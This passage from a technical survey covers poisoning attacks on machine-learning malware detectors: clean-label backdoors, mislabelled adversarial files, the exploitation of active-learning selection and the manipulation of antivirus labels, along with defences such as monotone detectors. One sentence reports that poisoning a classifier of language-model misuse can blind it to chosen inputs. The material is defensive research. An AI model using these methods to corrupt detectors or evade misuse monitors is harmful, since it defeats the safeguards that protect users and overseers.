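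The attack did less damage than a simple majority count would predict. The 234 families averaged about 1,000 files each, and the false examples numbered 6,000, or 1% of the training set. They outnumbered an average family by about six to one, yet LightGBM still caught nearly half of its files. The majority count assumes that the false examples are exact copies of the family's files, and these were not. LightGBM could also learn about a family from related malware, since it still caught 39% of the files when the family was left out of training.

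Increasing the poison to 8% lowered overall accuracy to 88–89%, which made the attack conspicuous, but the detectors still caught 14–27% of the targeted family.

Shapira and colleagues used a clean-label backdoor to hide a single malware file. They added the same inert marker to many harmless files and to the malware file, which then evaded detection only when it carried the marker. The classifier could still detect other files from the same malware family.

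Shapira and colleagues ran this attack separately for each of 23,400 malware files. Hiding a file completely required poisoning an average of 8.7% of the training set for LightGBM and 7.5% for the neural network, or roughly 52,000 and 45,000 files. These files all belonged to the benign class, so the attacker controlled about 17% and 15% of that class. Overall accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points for both models, from 97.9% to 97.1% and from 95.7% to 94.9%. The researchers estimate that an attacker uploading files to a public collection would need a few million.

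The experiments also included real copies of the WannaCry ransomware. With 8% contamination, the detectors classified the marked copies as benign, and accuracy fell by no more than 0.5%. This kind of marker should not affect what a program does, so the malware should still have worked.

Whether a vendor notices poisoning depends on what it tests. Shapira and colleagues kept 20 files from each family for testing and raised an alarm if accuracy on any family fell by more than 20 percentage points after retraining. With LightGBM, this caught 99% of the attacks on families but only 0.02% of the attacks on single files.

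The closest earlier work is Severi, Meyer and colleagues' *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020). Their backdoors also used correctly labelled files, and they chose the trigger's features with methods designed to explain a classifier's decisions. The attacks worked on several models and on Windows programs, PDFs and Android apps. The team also built a tool that marks a Windows program without changing its behaviour. Shapira and colleagues argue that this attack loses much of its strength when the attacker cannot adjust features freely, and report that their own did 16% better under that restriction at 4% contamination. The comparison needs independent confirmation because they developed the rival attack. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) continues this line of work with a selective backdoor, meant to protect only some malware.

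### The same kind of file with right and wrong labels

Attackers can use the same files for evasion and poisoning. In *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, Kozák and Jureček (2025) tested whether files that are good at one are also good at the other. They used adversarial examples, which are files altered to make a detector misjudge them. Some were malware altered to look harmless, and others were harmless programs altered to look like malware.

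Success in evasion did not carry over to poisoning. One tool produced harmless programs that fooled their target 97.6% of the time. Poisoning a LightGBM detector's training set with these files at a stated rate of 10% lowered its detection rate only from 62.4% to 59.6%, with false positives held at 1%. Across all the tools, the poisoned detectors caught between 59.6% and 63.8% of malware, and four of the 16 did slightly better than the clean one. The effect may have been small partly because many of the files had been altered to fool a neural network, which works very differently from LightGBM.

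These detectors learned from only 2,000 files, and their detection rate was just 62.4% without poisoning, so they had little performance to lose. In a test with 30,000 files, the detection rate was 83.9% after poisoning with altered harmless programs and 86.1% after poisoning with altered malware. Harmless files may therefore be slightly more effective as poison.

The stated rate is ambiguous. Kozák and Jureček define it as a share of the whole training set, but they also describe 100% contamination as replacing every file in one class. On the second reading, "10%" means 10% of one class and 5% of the whole set. That reading also implies that the altered files kept their correct labels.

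Košťál and Jureček (2026) found in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* that wrong labels make a large difference. They used several tools to alter files from RawMal-TF, a public collection of Windows malware, then added some of the altered files to a detector's training data and tested the detector on others. For each of their two data sets, they trained 99 detectors, varying the contamination rate from 0.1% to 20% and the share of added files that were mislabelled from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. The mislabelling represents a defender who relies on another detector for labels and inherits its mistakes.

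The first data set contains 17 malware families. Without poisoning, 26.1% of the altered malware evaded the LightGBM detector. With a contamination rate of 0.5% and every added file labelled "benign", 92.8% evaded it. The F1 score on ordinary files was 0.996 both before and after poisoning. When the added files had correct labels, evasion fell below 26.1% at almost every contamination rate, because the detector had learned to recognise altered malware. Mislabelling a fifth of the added files was enough to reverse this benefit.

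The detector probably learned to associate traces left by the tools with harmless files. If so, the effect resembles a backdoor, though nobody designed a trigger. An attacker would have to alter malware with similar tools to benefit, because unaltered malware remained as detectable as before.

The 92.8% figure comes from conditions that unusually favoured the attacker. The 17 families contain many similar files, and the clean detector trained on them caught only 27.5% of the malware in the second, more varied data set. The second data set's own detector already missed 72.9% of altered malware before any poisoning, so poisoning could not raise the miss rate by as much. The poisoning experiment also included some duplicate and unaltered files that one tool had produced by mistake, though Košťál and Jureček expect the effect to be minor. They did not check whether the altered programs still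 ran, and the tools sometimes fail to preserve a program's function as they are supposed to.

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The table gives every outcome as an error, so a higher number is always worse for the defender. "Misses" are the share of the relevant malware that the detector fails to catch.

| Study | Goal | Data and model | Attacker's knowledge | Contamination of whole set | Before → after | Do altered files still work? |
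|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nelson and colleagues, 2008 | Overall | Email, SpamBayes | A substitute sample of email | 1% | Usable → unusable, as it blocks wanted mail | Ordinary emails |
| Biggio and colleagues | Overall | 100 digit images, linear SVM | Training data and algorithm | 1% (one image) | Error 2–5% → 15–20% | Not software |
| Suya and colleagues | Overall | Enron email, linear SVM | Training data and algorithm | 2.9% (3% of the clean set) | Error 2.9% → 34.8% | Not software |
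| Aryal and colleagues | Overall | Windows files, logistic regression | None | 10% | Error 7.7% → 16.7% | Files unchanged |
| Kozák and Jureček | Overall | 2,000 Windows files, LightGBM | Another detector, but not the training data | 5% or 10% | Misses 37.6% → 36.2–40.4% | Tools aim to preserve function |
| Shapira and colleagues, family | One family | EMBER, LightGBM | Model and features | 1% | Misses 5% → 53% | Some would not |
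| Shapira and colleagues, single file | One marked file | EMBER, LightGBM | Features and benign files | 8.7% | Misses 0.8% → 100% | Yes, by design |
| Košťál and Jureček | Altered malware | 17 families, LightGBM | Other detectors | 0.5%, all mislabelled | Misses 26.1% → 92.8% | Not checked |

The attack with mislabelled adversarial files has a contamination rate one-seventeenth that of the single-file backdoor, but this doesn't make it 17 times as potent, because the two attacks have different goals. The first hides any malware that certain tools have altered, and it needs wrong labels. The backdoor hides one chosen file using only correctly labelled examples, so careful labelling by hand would not stop it. The experiments also used different training data, and the detectors had different error rates before the attack.

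How much poisoning a detector tolerates can depend on which error is measured, even within one experiment. In Košťál and Jureček's first data set, all 99 detectors kept an F1 score of at least 0.989 on ordinary files, so by that measure the detector tolerated 20% contamination. But it missed too much altered malware to tolerate even 0.1%, the lowest rate tested, if at least a fifth of the added files were mislabelled.

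The attacker's knowledge makes a similar difference. Biggio and colleagues designed their image for a particular training set, while Aryal and colleagues flipped labels blindly. If the first attack does more damage at a tenth of the rate, the attacker's knowledge could explain the gap, even if digit classifiers are no more fragile than malware detectors. Testing this would require running both attacks on the same detector.

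A high poisoning rate in the table may also reflect a weak attack. Kozák and Jureček reused files made for evasion rather than optimising them as poison. They cite an earlier targeted attack on logistic regression that needed 15% contamination to hide more than 80% of the selected malware. Neither their rate nor the 15% shows how much poisoning a classifier can withstand, because a better attack might succeed with far less.

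### Measured damage and the proved limits

The SVM's 34.8% test error on the Enron emails is far worse than theory requires. Suppose an algorithm could search all linear rules for the one with the fewest mistakes on the poisoned training set. If the clean rule is wrong on about 2.9% of the clean training emails, its total mistakes equal at most 5.9% of the number of clean emails, even if it gets every poisoned email wrong. The rule found by the search makes no more mistakes than that, so it is wrong on at most 5.9% of the clean training emails.

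The SVM does so much worse because it minimises the hinge loss rather than the number of mistakes, so a few extreme emails can outweigh many ordinary ones. The 3% budget added only 2.7 percentage points of error on the digits 6 and 9, where poisoned examples cannot be nearly as extreme. An ordinary SVM came close to what an exhaustive search could guarantee on those digits.

For attacks on single files, the measured contamination rates are much higher than the rates covered by the theoretical guarantees. The bound of order $h \cdot d$ becomes meaningless at about 0.04% contamination for a linear rule with EMBER's 2,381 features, whereas Shapira and colleagues needed 7.5–8.7%. LightGBM and neural networks can express more complicated rules, so the bound is probably even less informative for them. But Shapira and colleagues used only correctly labelled files and one kind of marker, so their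 figures apply only to that attack. An attacker who could also influence labels might need much less contamination.

A more basic reason the theorems don't cover backdoors is that their limits on average error and on targeted poisoning assume the file being classified comes from the clean distribution. A file with a backdoor trigger, such as a marker or the traces of an altering tool, may have almost no chance of appearing in that distribution. A detector could therefore have zero error on the clean distribution, and satisfy all of those bounds, while missing all the malware that carries the trigger.

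## Experiments on detectors that are retrained on new attacks

A single contamination rate describes the training set of a detector that is trained once. A detector that is retrained every month selects some of its own training data, and the attacker's share of the selected files can be very different from their share of incoming files.

### How selection changes the attacker's share

Suppose a vendor receives 50,000 files in a month and can label only 400 of them. An attacker sends 40 of the files, and the system selects all 40 for labelling. The attacker's files make up 0.08% of the files received but 10% of those labelled. If the vendor had picked its 400 files at random, it would have labelled fewer than one of the attacker's files on average.

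Let $a$ be the attacker's share of arrivals, $q$ the fraction of all arrivals that the system selects, and $q_A$ the fraction of the attacker's files that it selects. The attacker's share of the new labels is then

$$a \cdot \frac{q_A}{q}.$$

In the example, $a$ is 0.08%, $q$ is 0.8% and $q_A$ is 1, so selection multiplies the attacker's share by 125. The multiplier cannot exceed $1/q$, so a vendor with many files and few analysts is the most exposed. The multiplier falls to zero if none of the attacker's files are selected. The attacker then has no influence on the new labels, but the defender also learns nothing from those files.

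Active learning usually selects the files that the detector classifies with the least confidence. A malware author who alters a program only until it passes leaves it just on the benign side of the boundary, where confidence is low. The system may therefore select such files at a high rate even if their author never considered the training data. These files also tend to have more influence than their number suggests, because examples that are already classified correctly and by a wide margin have no effect on a linear rule like Drebin's.

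An attacker could use up the labelling budget without submitting any malware. In the example, 400 harmless files that are hard to classify would fill it, although they make up only 0.8% of arrivals. All the labels would be correct, but the detector would learn nothing about that month's new malware.

The effect of a 10% share of the new labels depends on how the vendor updates the detector. If the vendor adds the 400 files to an archive of 200,000 and trains from scratch, the attacker's 40 files are 0.02% of the training set. If it fine-tunes the existing detector on the new labels alone, they are 10% of the data in that update, although the detector still starts from what it learned earlier.

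In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) studied AdvDA, a Windows malware detector that is trained each month on roughly 9,000 older files and 500 new ones. Its training objective gives the average error on the new files half the weight of the average error on the old ones. An attacker who controlled 50 of the 500 new files would therefore control about 0.5% of the training files but 3.3% of the weight in the classification error.

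Labels also take time, because sandboxes have queues and analysts are scarce. Some detectors therefore use pseudo-labelling, retraining on their own confident verdicts. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) describes how DroidEvolver, an earlier Android detector that did this, failed without any attacker involved. When other researchers tested it with a realistic balance of malware and harmless apps, it reinforced its own mistakes until its performance suddenly collapsed. ADAPT reduces this risk by setting separate confidence thresholds for malware and benign files, since malware changes faster.

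Pseudo-labelling gives attackers an incentive to move away from the decision boundary instead of staying near it. Under active learning, an analyst would probably not review malware that the detector confidently classifies as benign, but pseudo-labelling would add it to the training set with a false "benign" label. Alam and colleagues did not test their method against an attacker, so their results don't establish how much of this poisoning it can withstand.

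### Three years of attacked Android apps

Herzog and colleagues ran the most detailed test of what happens when attacked files enter active learning. They used 224,965 apps from Google's store, dated 2021 to 2024. An app counts as malware if at least two antivirus engines on VirusTotal flag it, and about a tenth of the apps do. They trained each detector on the 2021 apps and retrained it every month. They used the first six months of 2022 for tuning and report results for the 30 months from July 2022 to December 2024.

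Every month, each detector received correct labels for 400 new apps, in most cases those it had classified with the least confidence. The collection averages about 4,700 apps a month, so each detector received labels for about one app in 12. Selection could therefore multiply an attacker's share by at most about 12 in an average month, far less than the 125 in the invented example.

The experiment has three settings. The first has no attack. In the attack without feedback, the attacker alters malware that the current detector catches, but the altered apps never enter retraining. In the attack with feedback, the attacker alters every malware app from January 2022 onwards, and the altered version replaces the original in the pool from which the detector selects apps to label.

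The attacks only add code, up to 100 pieces per app, taken from harmless apps. Herzog and colleagues used earlier measurements of the code to calculate its effect on each app's features. In the experiments without feedback, they tested five attackers with different amounts of knowledge. Five of the 18 detectors are monotone, meaning that added features can never lower their malware score. Against the other 13, an attacker who added random pieces without knowing the detector's features hid an average of 62.3% of the malware that the detector would otherwise have caught. An attacker with full knowledge of the model hid 96.4%. The experiments with feedback use only this strongest attacker, who sees each month's updated detector before altering the next apps.

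The attack with feedback has two versions. In the simpler one, the attacker stops as soon as the detector classifies the app as benign. In the other, the attacker continues until the detector's confidence also looks high enough, based on the cut-offs of the previous six months, for the app to avoid selection for labelling.

| Detector | F1, no attack | F1, feedback | F1, feedback, attacker avoids selection | Evaded, no feedback | Evaded, feedback | Evaded, feedback, attacker avoids selection |
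|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin (linear) | 0.305 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TIF (neural network trained to resist drift) | 0.396 | 0.019 | 0.004 | 100% | 96.7% | 99.4% |
| LightGBM (decision trees) | 0.381 | 0.091 | 0.054 | 100% | 80.7% | 82.9% |
| DeepDrebin (neural network) | 0.375 | 0.174 | 0.177 | 100% | 55.4% | 49.5% |
| RAMDA (neural network built to resist additions) | 0.363 | 0.252 | 0.258 | 64.4% | 36.2% | 34.4% |
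| DRMD (reinforcement learning) | 0.436 | 0.323 | 0.341 | 100% | 26.0% | 20.7% |
| DeepSets, fixed vocabulary | 0.429 | 0.337 | 0.317 | 97.1% | 19.7% | 15.4% |
| DeepSets, open vocabulary | 0.481 | 0.367 | 0.303 | 96.5% | 24.5% | 24.5% |
| MalSets (monotone) | 0.384 | 0.384 | 0.384 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The evasion rates count only malware that the detector would have caught in its unaltered form. The rates without feedback are averages over the months, while those with feedback pool all 30 months, so small differences between the two kinds of rate mean little.

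The large differences between detectors are hard to dismiss. Retraining on attacked apps cut DRMD's evasion rate from 100% to 26% and raised its F1 score from zero to 0.323, about three quarters of its score without an attack. Drebin did not recover at all. Eight of the 13 non-monotone detectors still had an F1 score below 0.1 when retraining included attacked apps.

The detectors that recovered best weight new data heavily. Herzog and colleagues' two DeepSets models fine-tune on only the latest 400 labels, and DRMD uses its newest 5,000. This may explain part of their recovery, though the experiment does not isolate this effect. DeepDrebin recovered partially even though it retrains on all its labels, so weighting recent data heavily cannot be the only cause.

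How well retraining works probably also depends on the form of the detector's rule. In Drebin's linear rule, a string taken from a harmless app has the same weight in every app that contains it. Retraining can reduce that weight, but this also makes harmless apps that contain the string look more suspicious. A neural network can learn that a combination of strings is suspicious even if each string is common in harmless apps.

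Avoiding selection helped the attacker against only some detectors. It hurt LightGBM and TIF, which were already failing, and lowered the F1 score of the open-vocabulary DeepSets model from 0.367 to 0.303, but DRMD caught slightly more attacked malware than before. One likely reason is that the attacker has to guess the selection cut-off from past months and can make only a limited number of additions. Apps that fall short of the cut-off can still reach an analyst.

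The simpler attack also made DRMD's confidence a much worse guide to which of its verdicts were wrong. A measure of this, on which higher is worse, rose from 9.4 to 17.7. It was only 10.0 when the attacker also avoided selection. This kind of damage could matter for a system that chooses its training data by confidence, even while the F1 score is recovering.

All the labels in this experiment were correct. Every altered malware app that the detector selected went into training as malware, so the attacker was in effect giving the defender examples of the attack. Košťál and Jureček found the same benefit with a fixed training set, but it reversed when enough of the altered files were labelled "benign". The Android results show how detectors respond to data that adapts to them, but not how they respond to false labels.

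These experiments don't show how much poisoning a detector can withstand either. The attacker altered every malware app in every month, so the contamination rate was never varied. The attacker also chose each alteration to get past the current detector, without considering what the next detector would learn from it. Someone who set out to poison the detector might choose different apps, including harmless ones.

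The detectors also performed poorly before any attack. The best F1 score over the test months was 0.481, whereas the same model had scored about 0.79 during the tuning period in early 2022. Few vendors would want to use a detector that recovers to three quarters of such a low score.

### Detectors whose score cannot fall

The attacks on the Android detectors work because evidence of harmlessness can outweigh evidence of malice. Suppose a linear detector assigns a weight of +3 to the ability to send text messages and −1 to each of several harmless strings. An app that can send messages scores 3, but if its author adds four of the harmless strings, it scores −1 and passes.

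A monotone detector rules this out. If $S$ is the set of strings in an app and $T$ is any set of added strings, its score $f$ satisfies

$$f(S \cup T) \geq f(S).$$

The linear detector becomes monotone if no weight may be negative. The app in the example then scores at least 3 no matter what its author adds.

No attack in the Android study evaded any of the five monotone detectors. This follows from the inequality, so it holds for any attack that only adds features, including future ones. The guarantee doesn't cover attacks that remove or disguise malicious features, which Herzog and colleagues did not test. They describe removing malicious features without breaking the malware as an open problem.

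The drawback of a monotone detector is that it cannot use any feature as evidence that an app is harmless. A genuine messaging app sends text messages, as some malware does. An ordinary detector can use the app's other features to lower its score, but a monotone one cannot. If all of a malware app's visible strings also occur in some harmless app, the harmless app must score at least as high as the malware. This is true of 32% of the malware with a vocabulary of 10,000 strings, 14% with 100,000 strings, and only 3% with no limit on the vocabulary.

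| Monotone detector | F1 | F1 of the ordinary version | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin with non-negative weights | 0.236 | 0.305 | 23% |
| LightGBM, monotone | 0.239 | 0.381 | 37% |
| DeepDrebin with non-negative weights | 0.131 | 0.375 | 65% |
| DeepSets, fixed vocabulary, monotone | 0.350 | 0.429 | 18% |
| MalSets | 0.384 | 0.481 | 20% |

The fixed-vocabulary DeepSets model loses the smallest share of its score, but MalSets, the monotone version of the open-vocabulary model, has the highest score of the five. Its text encoder turns each string into numbers, so it can use strings absent from its training data, and 85% of the distinct strings in the test period do not occur in the 2021 apps. A small network then gives each string 200 values, and the model keeps only the highest value in each position across the app. The app's final score is a sum of these maxima with positive weights,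 so adding a string can raise the score but never lower it.

Only this last step has to be monotone, so the earlier network can still learn complicated patterns. Without an attack, MalSets still scores slightly higher than ordinary DeepDrebin, and under attack it has the highest F1 score of all the detectors. In the simpler attack with feedback, it leads the ordinary DeepSets model only narrowly, by 0.384 to 0.367, and the scores varied by 0.01 to 0.02 between repeated runs.

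The monotone detectors have exactly the same F1 scores whether or not retraining includes attacked apps. This is probably because the attacker keeps only additions that lower the detector's score for an app, and no addition lowers a monotone detector's score. The attacked apps used in retraining would then have been identical to the originals, so the experiment would never have exposed a monotone detector to contaminated training data.

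Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that monotonicity does not prevent poisoning. The inequality constrains how a trained detector responds to added features, but training still determines how much each feature counts. They suggest that an attacker might poison MalSets by adding malicious features to harmless apps. Labelling by hand might not help, because "benign" would be the correct label for such an app.

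### Learning one attack and meeting another

The Android attacker adapted to every new detector but always used the same technique. Li and colleagues studied how much training a detector on one kind of attack helps it against another. They attacked AdvDA, which converts each Windows file into an image before classifying it. It trains a neural network to represent older and newer malware similarly so that old labels stay useful.

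The data cover March to December 2024, except June. Each month from July to November, the researchers retrained the detector with 500 labelled files chosen at random from that month, then tested it on the following month's malware. They generated the altered training files themselves and used none from an attacker, so the experiments test evasion.

Li and colleagues used two attacks. The first has full access to the model and changes the values of the image directly, whether or not the result corresponds to a working program. It evaded the undefended detector every time. The second alters the program while preserving what it does, and has access only to the detector's score. It succeeded 12.9% of the time, but in a separate check it succeeded more than 90% of the time against a different detector that does not adapt to drift. Li and colleagues think AdvDA resists the second attack because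 its network gives little weight to small, local changes in the image.

Training on files altered by the second attack cut that attack's success rate to 5.1% and left detection of ordinary malware almost unchanged, at 70.0% compared with 70.3%. But the attack on the image values still succeeded every time. The most effective training against large changes to the image values lowered that attack's success rate to 12.1%. This training barely changed the success rate of the attack on programs, which was 10.2%, and detection of ordinary malware fell to 57.5%.

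Detectors trained against small changes to the image missed 76–100% of malware when the same attack made changes four times as large.

Adding more altered files did not always produce a better detector. When Li and colleagues also replaced the older malware with altered versions, the attack on programs succeeded only 3.2% of the time, but the detector caught just 31.3% of ordinary malware. Preparing and training this detector took about 77 times as long as training the undefended version.

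The comparison between defences uses only malware that all nine versions of the detector caught before the attack, which left between 54 and 541 files per test. With so few files, the smaller differences could be chance, but the difference between 100% and 12% is too large for that. It suggests that the recoveries in the Android study may be specific to the technique that the attacker kept using. If an attacker switched techniques after each retraining, the detector might have learned little that helped against the new technique.

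### Attacking the selection step as well

In Yang, Lie and Papernot's *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026), a neural network classifies each file, and a separate drift detector picks out files that look unlike the training data. Analysts examine the most unusual ones, usually 500, and block any malware among them. An attack succeeds only if the classifier labels the file benign and the drift detector doesn't send it to an analyst.

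The tests used Windows files from BODMAS and Android apps from AndroZoo, a large research collection. In the month used to set the inspection cut-off, the 500 inspection slots covered about 8% of the Windows files and 12% of the Android apps. Attackers would find it easier to get past a vendor that can inspect only 400 of 50,000 files, or 0.8%.

The attacker knows 10% of the training files, builds a substitute model from them, and uses it to find one set of changes that can be applied to any malware file. The attacker can only increase feature values, and for Windows files can change only 17 of the 2,381 features.

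Larger changes generally helped the attack against the classifier alone, but could make it less successful against the combined system. One of the drift detectors, CADE, compresses each file into a few numbers and measures its distance from the centre of each class. Files with very large feature values end up far from both centres, so CADE flags them as unusual. The other, Transcendent, measures how far a file lies from a boundary between the classes. A file that is far from both classes can also be far from this boundary, so Transcendent may rate malware as typical even when CADE flags it.

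For the poisoning attack, Yang and colleagues turned the same changes into a backdoor trigger, which they added only to correctly labelled harmless files. To isolate the effect of the poison, they assumed that every new file added at retraining came from the attacker. On BODMAS, they added between 100 and 1,000 poisoned files, or about 0.3% to 2.8% of the whole training set if balancing made the two classes equal in size.

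With 100 poisoned Windows files, 87–100% of malware carrying the trigger passed the classifier, depending on which substitute model had produced the trigger. But 96–100% of it also passed an unpoisoned classifier. The trigger could evade the classifier without a backdoor, so these tests do not measure how much poisoning the classifier tolerates.

A weaker trigger gives a more informative comparison. When the attacker could change only 50 features of an Android app, about 72% of the malware passed the clean classifier. After the classifier was retrained with 4,000 poisoned apps (just under 5% of the balanced training set), about 87% passed, so poisoning added around 15 percentage points.

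More poison sometimes made the attack less successful against the classifier and drift detector together. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the compression, which has to preserve enough detail to reconstruct each file but has limited room near the centre of the benign class. As more poisoned files arrive, the model places files with the trigger further out, where CADE is more likely to flag them.

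Their measurements support this explanation only in part. They trained a large and a small compression model on each data set, with triggers from three substitute models, giving 12 combinations. From the smallest to the largest amount of poison, the average distance from the benign centre rose in seven combinations and fell in five. In all three combinations for the large model on Windows files, the change was contrary to the explanation.

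If the effect is real, a detector that withstands 1,000 poisoned files may still fail with 100, so a test at a high contamination rate does not show that the detector is safe at lower rates. The effect offers the defender little protection, since an attacker who knows about it can send fewer files.

Vendors can also use drift detection to decide when to retrain. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) found across 400 experiments that retraining only after a drift alarm gave accuracy comparable to retraining at regular intervals, with far fewer updates. The experiments did not include an attacker. An attacker who could introduce new malware without setting off the alarm might delay the update that would have caught it.

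Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison* that contaminating about 1% of the data used to update a classifier of language-model misuse could make it misclassify nearly all of the chosen inputs.

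## Contamination through antivirus labels, and evidence from real systems

Altering an app never changed its label in the Android retraining experiments, but it can in practice, because labels usually come from antivirus engines that scan the altered file.

### How engine verdicts become labels

VirusTotal accepts files from anyone, runs them through antivirus engines, and stores the files and verdicts for subscribers to download. People who build data sets typically label a file as malware if the number of engines that flag it reaches a threshold. Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, surveyed 115 academic papers that use VirusTotal to see how researchers combine the verdicts. They found that a threshold makes labels more stable but causes errors if badly chosen, and that the engines researchers trust most do not always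 perform well.

Many of the detectors in poisoning experiments were trained on antivirus labels. According to *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, the labels in the EMBER dataset came from VirusTotal, and most of the family labels in the BODMAS dataset came from the verdicts of several antivirus vendors.

An attacker can contaminate a data set without having access to it by submitting a file that the antivirus engines misclassify. Whoever later collects the file also copies the wrong label. In the label-flipping experiments on fixed training sets, by contrast, the researchers edited the labels directly.

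The threshold determines which kind of wrong label is easier to obtain. Suppose a file counts as malware once ten of 70 engines flag it. To get a harmless file labelled malware, the attacker has to fool ten engines. To get malware that 52 engines detect below the threshold, the attacker has to evade 43 of them. Even then, the file may still not be labelled benign, because many data set builders accept a file as benign only if hardly any engine flags it.

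### Correlated label errors

Counting votes works well if engines make their mistakes independently. If each of 13 engines is wrong about 5% of files, independently of the others, the probability that at least seven are wrong about the same file is

$$\sum_{k=7}^{13} \binom{13}{k}\, 0.05^k\, 0.95^{13-k} \approx 0.000001,$$

or about one file in a million. If 12 of the engines simply copy the thirteenth, the majority is wrong whenever that one engine is, which is 5% of the time.

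Real engines fall somewhere in between. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) describes how Zhu and colleagues rescanned about 14,000 malware samples every day for more than a year. They found five groups of highly correlated engines by looking at which ones changed their verdicts at similar times, and concluded that label copying is widespread in the industry.

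Even a moderate amount of copying removes most of the benefit of voting. Suppose the 13 engines form five groups of two or three, and the engines in each group always agree. The majority is then wrong only when at least three groups are wrong, which happens for about one file in 860, over a thousand times as often as with independent engines.

Vendors have run experiments to demonstrate this copying. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) describes one that the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab publicised in 2010. A German computer magazine created ten harmless files and told VirusTotal that Kaspersky detected them as malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 other companies had declared the files dangerous. The head of Dr.Web, a Russian competitor, told KrebsOnSecurity that his company had sent slightly modified clean files to antivirus testing laboratories and told them the files were clean.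 Seven products flagged the files at first, and half of all products flagged them a week later, although Dr.Web had never done so.

Errors can also be correlated between files. If an engine's signature wrongly matches one program, it probably matches the program's variants too, so 500 variants may all get the same wrong label. The bounds for random label noise do not cover such errors, and collecting more variants of a mislabelled program only adds more wrong labels.

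The 5% error rate in these calculations is an average over ordinary files, but an attacker can test each engine separately and submit only files that it misjudges. Even engines that err independently therefore offer less protection than the one-in-a-million figure suggests. Copying between engines makes the attack easier still, because after one engine is fooled, others may repeat its wrong label.

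### Getting harmless apps labelled as malware

*Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025) presents AndroVenom, an attack that makes antivirus engines label legitimate Android apps as malware. It adds a small file that the engines already recognise as malicious to a part of the app that common feature extractors ignore. The app still does nothing harmful when it runs, and a detector such as Drebin computes the same features for it as before. The engines correctly detect the malicious file, but the resulting label is wrong for the features that the detector learns from.

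In the journal version (2026), Lan and colleagues tested the labelling step on VirusTotal itself. They uploaded 160 altered apps, and an average of 13 of the 62 engines flagged each one. No engine flagged any of the 20,284 control apps, which they had repackaged without the malicious file, so the file must have caused the false labels. VirusTotal deleted the 160 apps at the researchers' request.

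They only simulated the poisoning, partly to avoid contaminating public data. They trained on 80% of about 41,000 apps, roughly half of them malware, and relabelled randomly chosen benign apps in the training set as malware. Contaminating 1% of the training set meant relabelling 328 apps, or about 2% of the benign class. They set each detector's threshold to allow a fixed false positive rate and measured how much malware it still caught, averaged over ten random splits of the data.

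| Detector | Caught at 0.1% false positives: clean → 1% → 10% poisoned | Caught at 1% false positives: clean → 1% → 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Drebin features, linear SVM | 60.1% → 56.9% → 39.7% | 92.4% → 91.4% → 74.6% |
| Drebin features, boosted trees | 85.2% → 83.9% → 76.8% | 96.5% → 96.0% → 94.1% |
| Drebin features, neural network | 54.9% → 43.3% → 6.2% | 90.3% → 88.3% → 56.6% |
| MaMaDroid (sequences of calls to programming interfaces), random forest | 60.0% → 56.4% → 50.1% | 85.8% → 85.0% → 83.5% |
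| MalScan (graphs of function calls), random forest | 67.8% → 66.0% → 62.8% | 88.4% → 88.5% → 86.4% |

Lan and colleagues describe the effect of 1% contamination as denial of service, which seems too strong for most of these detectors. Only the neural network's detection rate fell by more than four percentage points, and only under the stricter false positive limit. That drop was 11.6 points, less than the standard deviation of 13.5 points between splits. Each test set contained about 4,150 benign apps, so a false positive rate of 0.1% corresponds to about four apps, and a few unusual ones can move a threshold set at that rate.

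Contamination of 10% did clear damage, but how much depended heavily on the model. The neural network became useless at the stricter limit, while the boosted trees still caught more than three quarters of the malware. Because the relabelled apps were chosen at random, the results do not show how much damage an attacker could do by choosing them carefully.

The targeted attack needed far fewer examples. Lan and colleagues tried to make the detectors flag TikTok by adding slightly different versions of it to the training set, all labelled as malware. Five versions make up 0.015% of the training set. With that many and a false positive limit of 1%, four of the five detectors flagged TikTok in every run, and the fifth, a neural network, flagged it in 80% of runs. Detection of actual malware hardly changed.

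The false positive limit again makes a large difference. At 0.1%, poisoning with five versions never succeeded against the linear SVM or the boosted trees, but it succeeded in 60% of runs against the neural network and 80–90% against the random forests. With 500 versions, it always succeeded against the boosted trees. The linear SVM never flagged TikTok, even with 1,000 versions, or about 3% of the training set. A 1% limit allows about 41 false alarms among the benign test apps, and the poisoning evidently raised TikTok's score enough to make it one of them. A 0.1% limit allows only about four, so TikTok needs a higher score to be flagged.

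Five examples can be enough because they only have to outweigh the other training examples near the target. A few false labels can hide a rare malware family for the same reason. But the 0.015% figure comes from a single app, so other apps may need more or fewer examples. Lan and colleagues also created the app's variants by changing feature values directly, without building actual apps.

### One engine or thirteen as the source of labels

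*Weaponizing Ground Truth* extends the attack to Windows files and to both kinds of false label. Training on modified malware that the engines label benign makes a detector miss the original malware, and training on harmless software that they label malicious makes it raise false alarms. Engines often depend on short byte patterns, while a learned detector usually uses features of the whole file, so a small change can reverse an engine's verdict but barely alter the features the detector uses. The attacker does not need to know which detector will be trained on the file.

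The researchers tested 13 antivirus engines that they could run themselves. Small changes made an engine call malware benign in 91% of attempts on average, and in 83% for Microsoft Defender, the most resistant engine. Changes meant to make engines call benign software malicious worked on ten of the 13, with an average success rate of 86%. Avast and AVG changed their verdicts on malware at exactly the same rate, 99.12%, which suggests that the two engines are related.

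To measure the effect on learned detectors, the researchers picked 30 malware files and 30 harmless ones as targets. Eight detectors, ranging from boosted trees to neural networks that read raw bytes or treat the file as an image, classified all 60 correctly before the attack. For each target, the researchers added between 5 and 100 altered copies to a training set of about 169,000 files and retrained the detectors. The attack succeeded on a target if the detector then misclassified the original file.

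They compared labels from Microsoft Defender alone with labels that marked a file as malware if any of the 13 engines flagged it and as benign otherwise.

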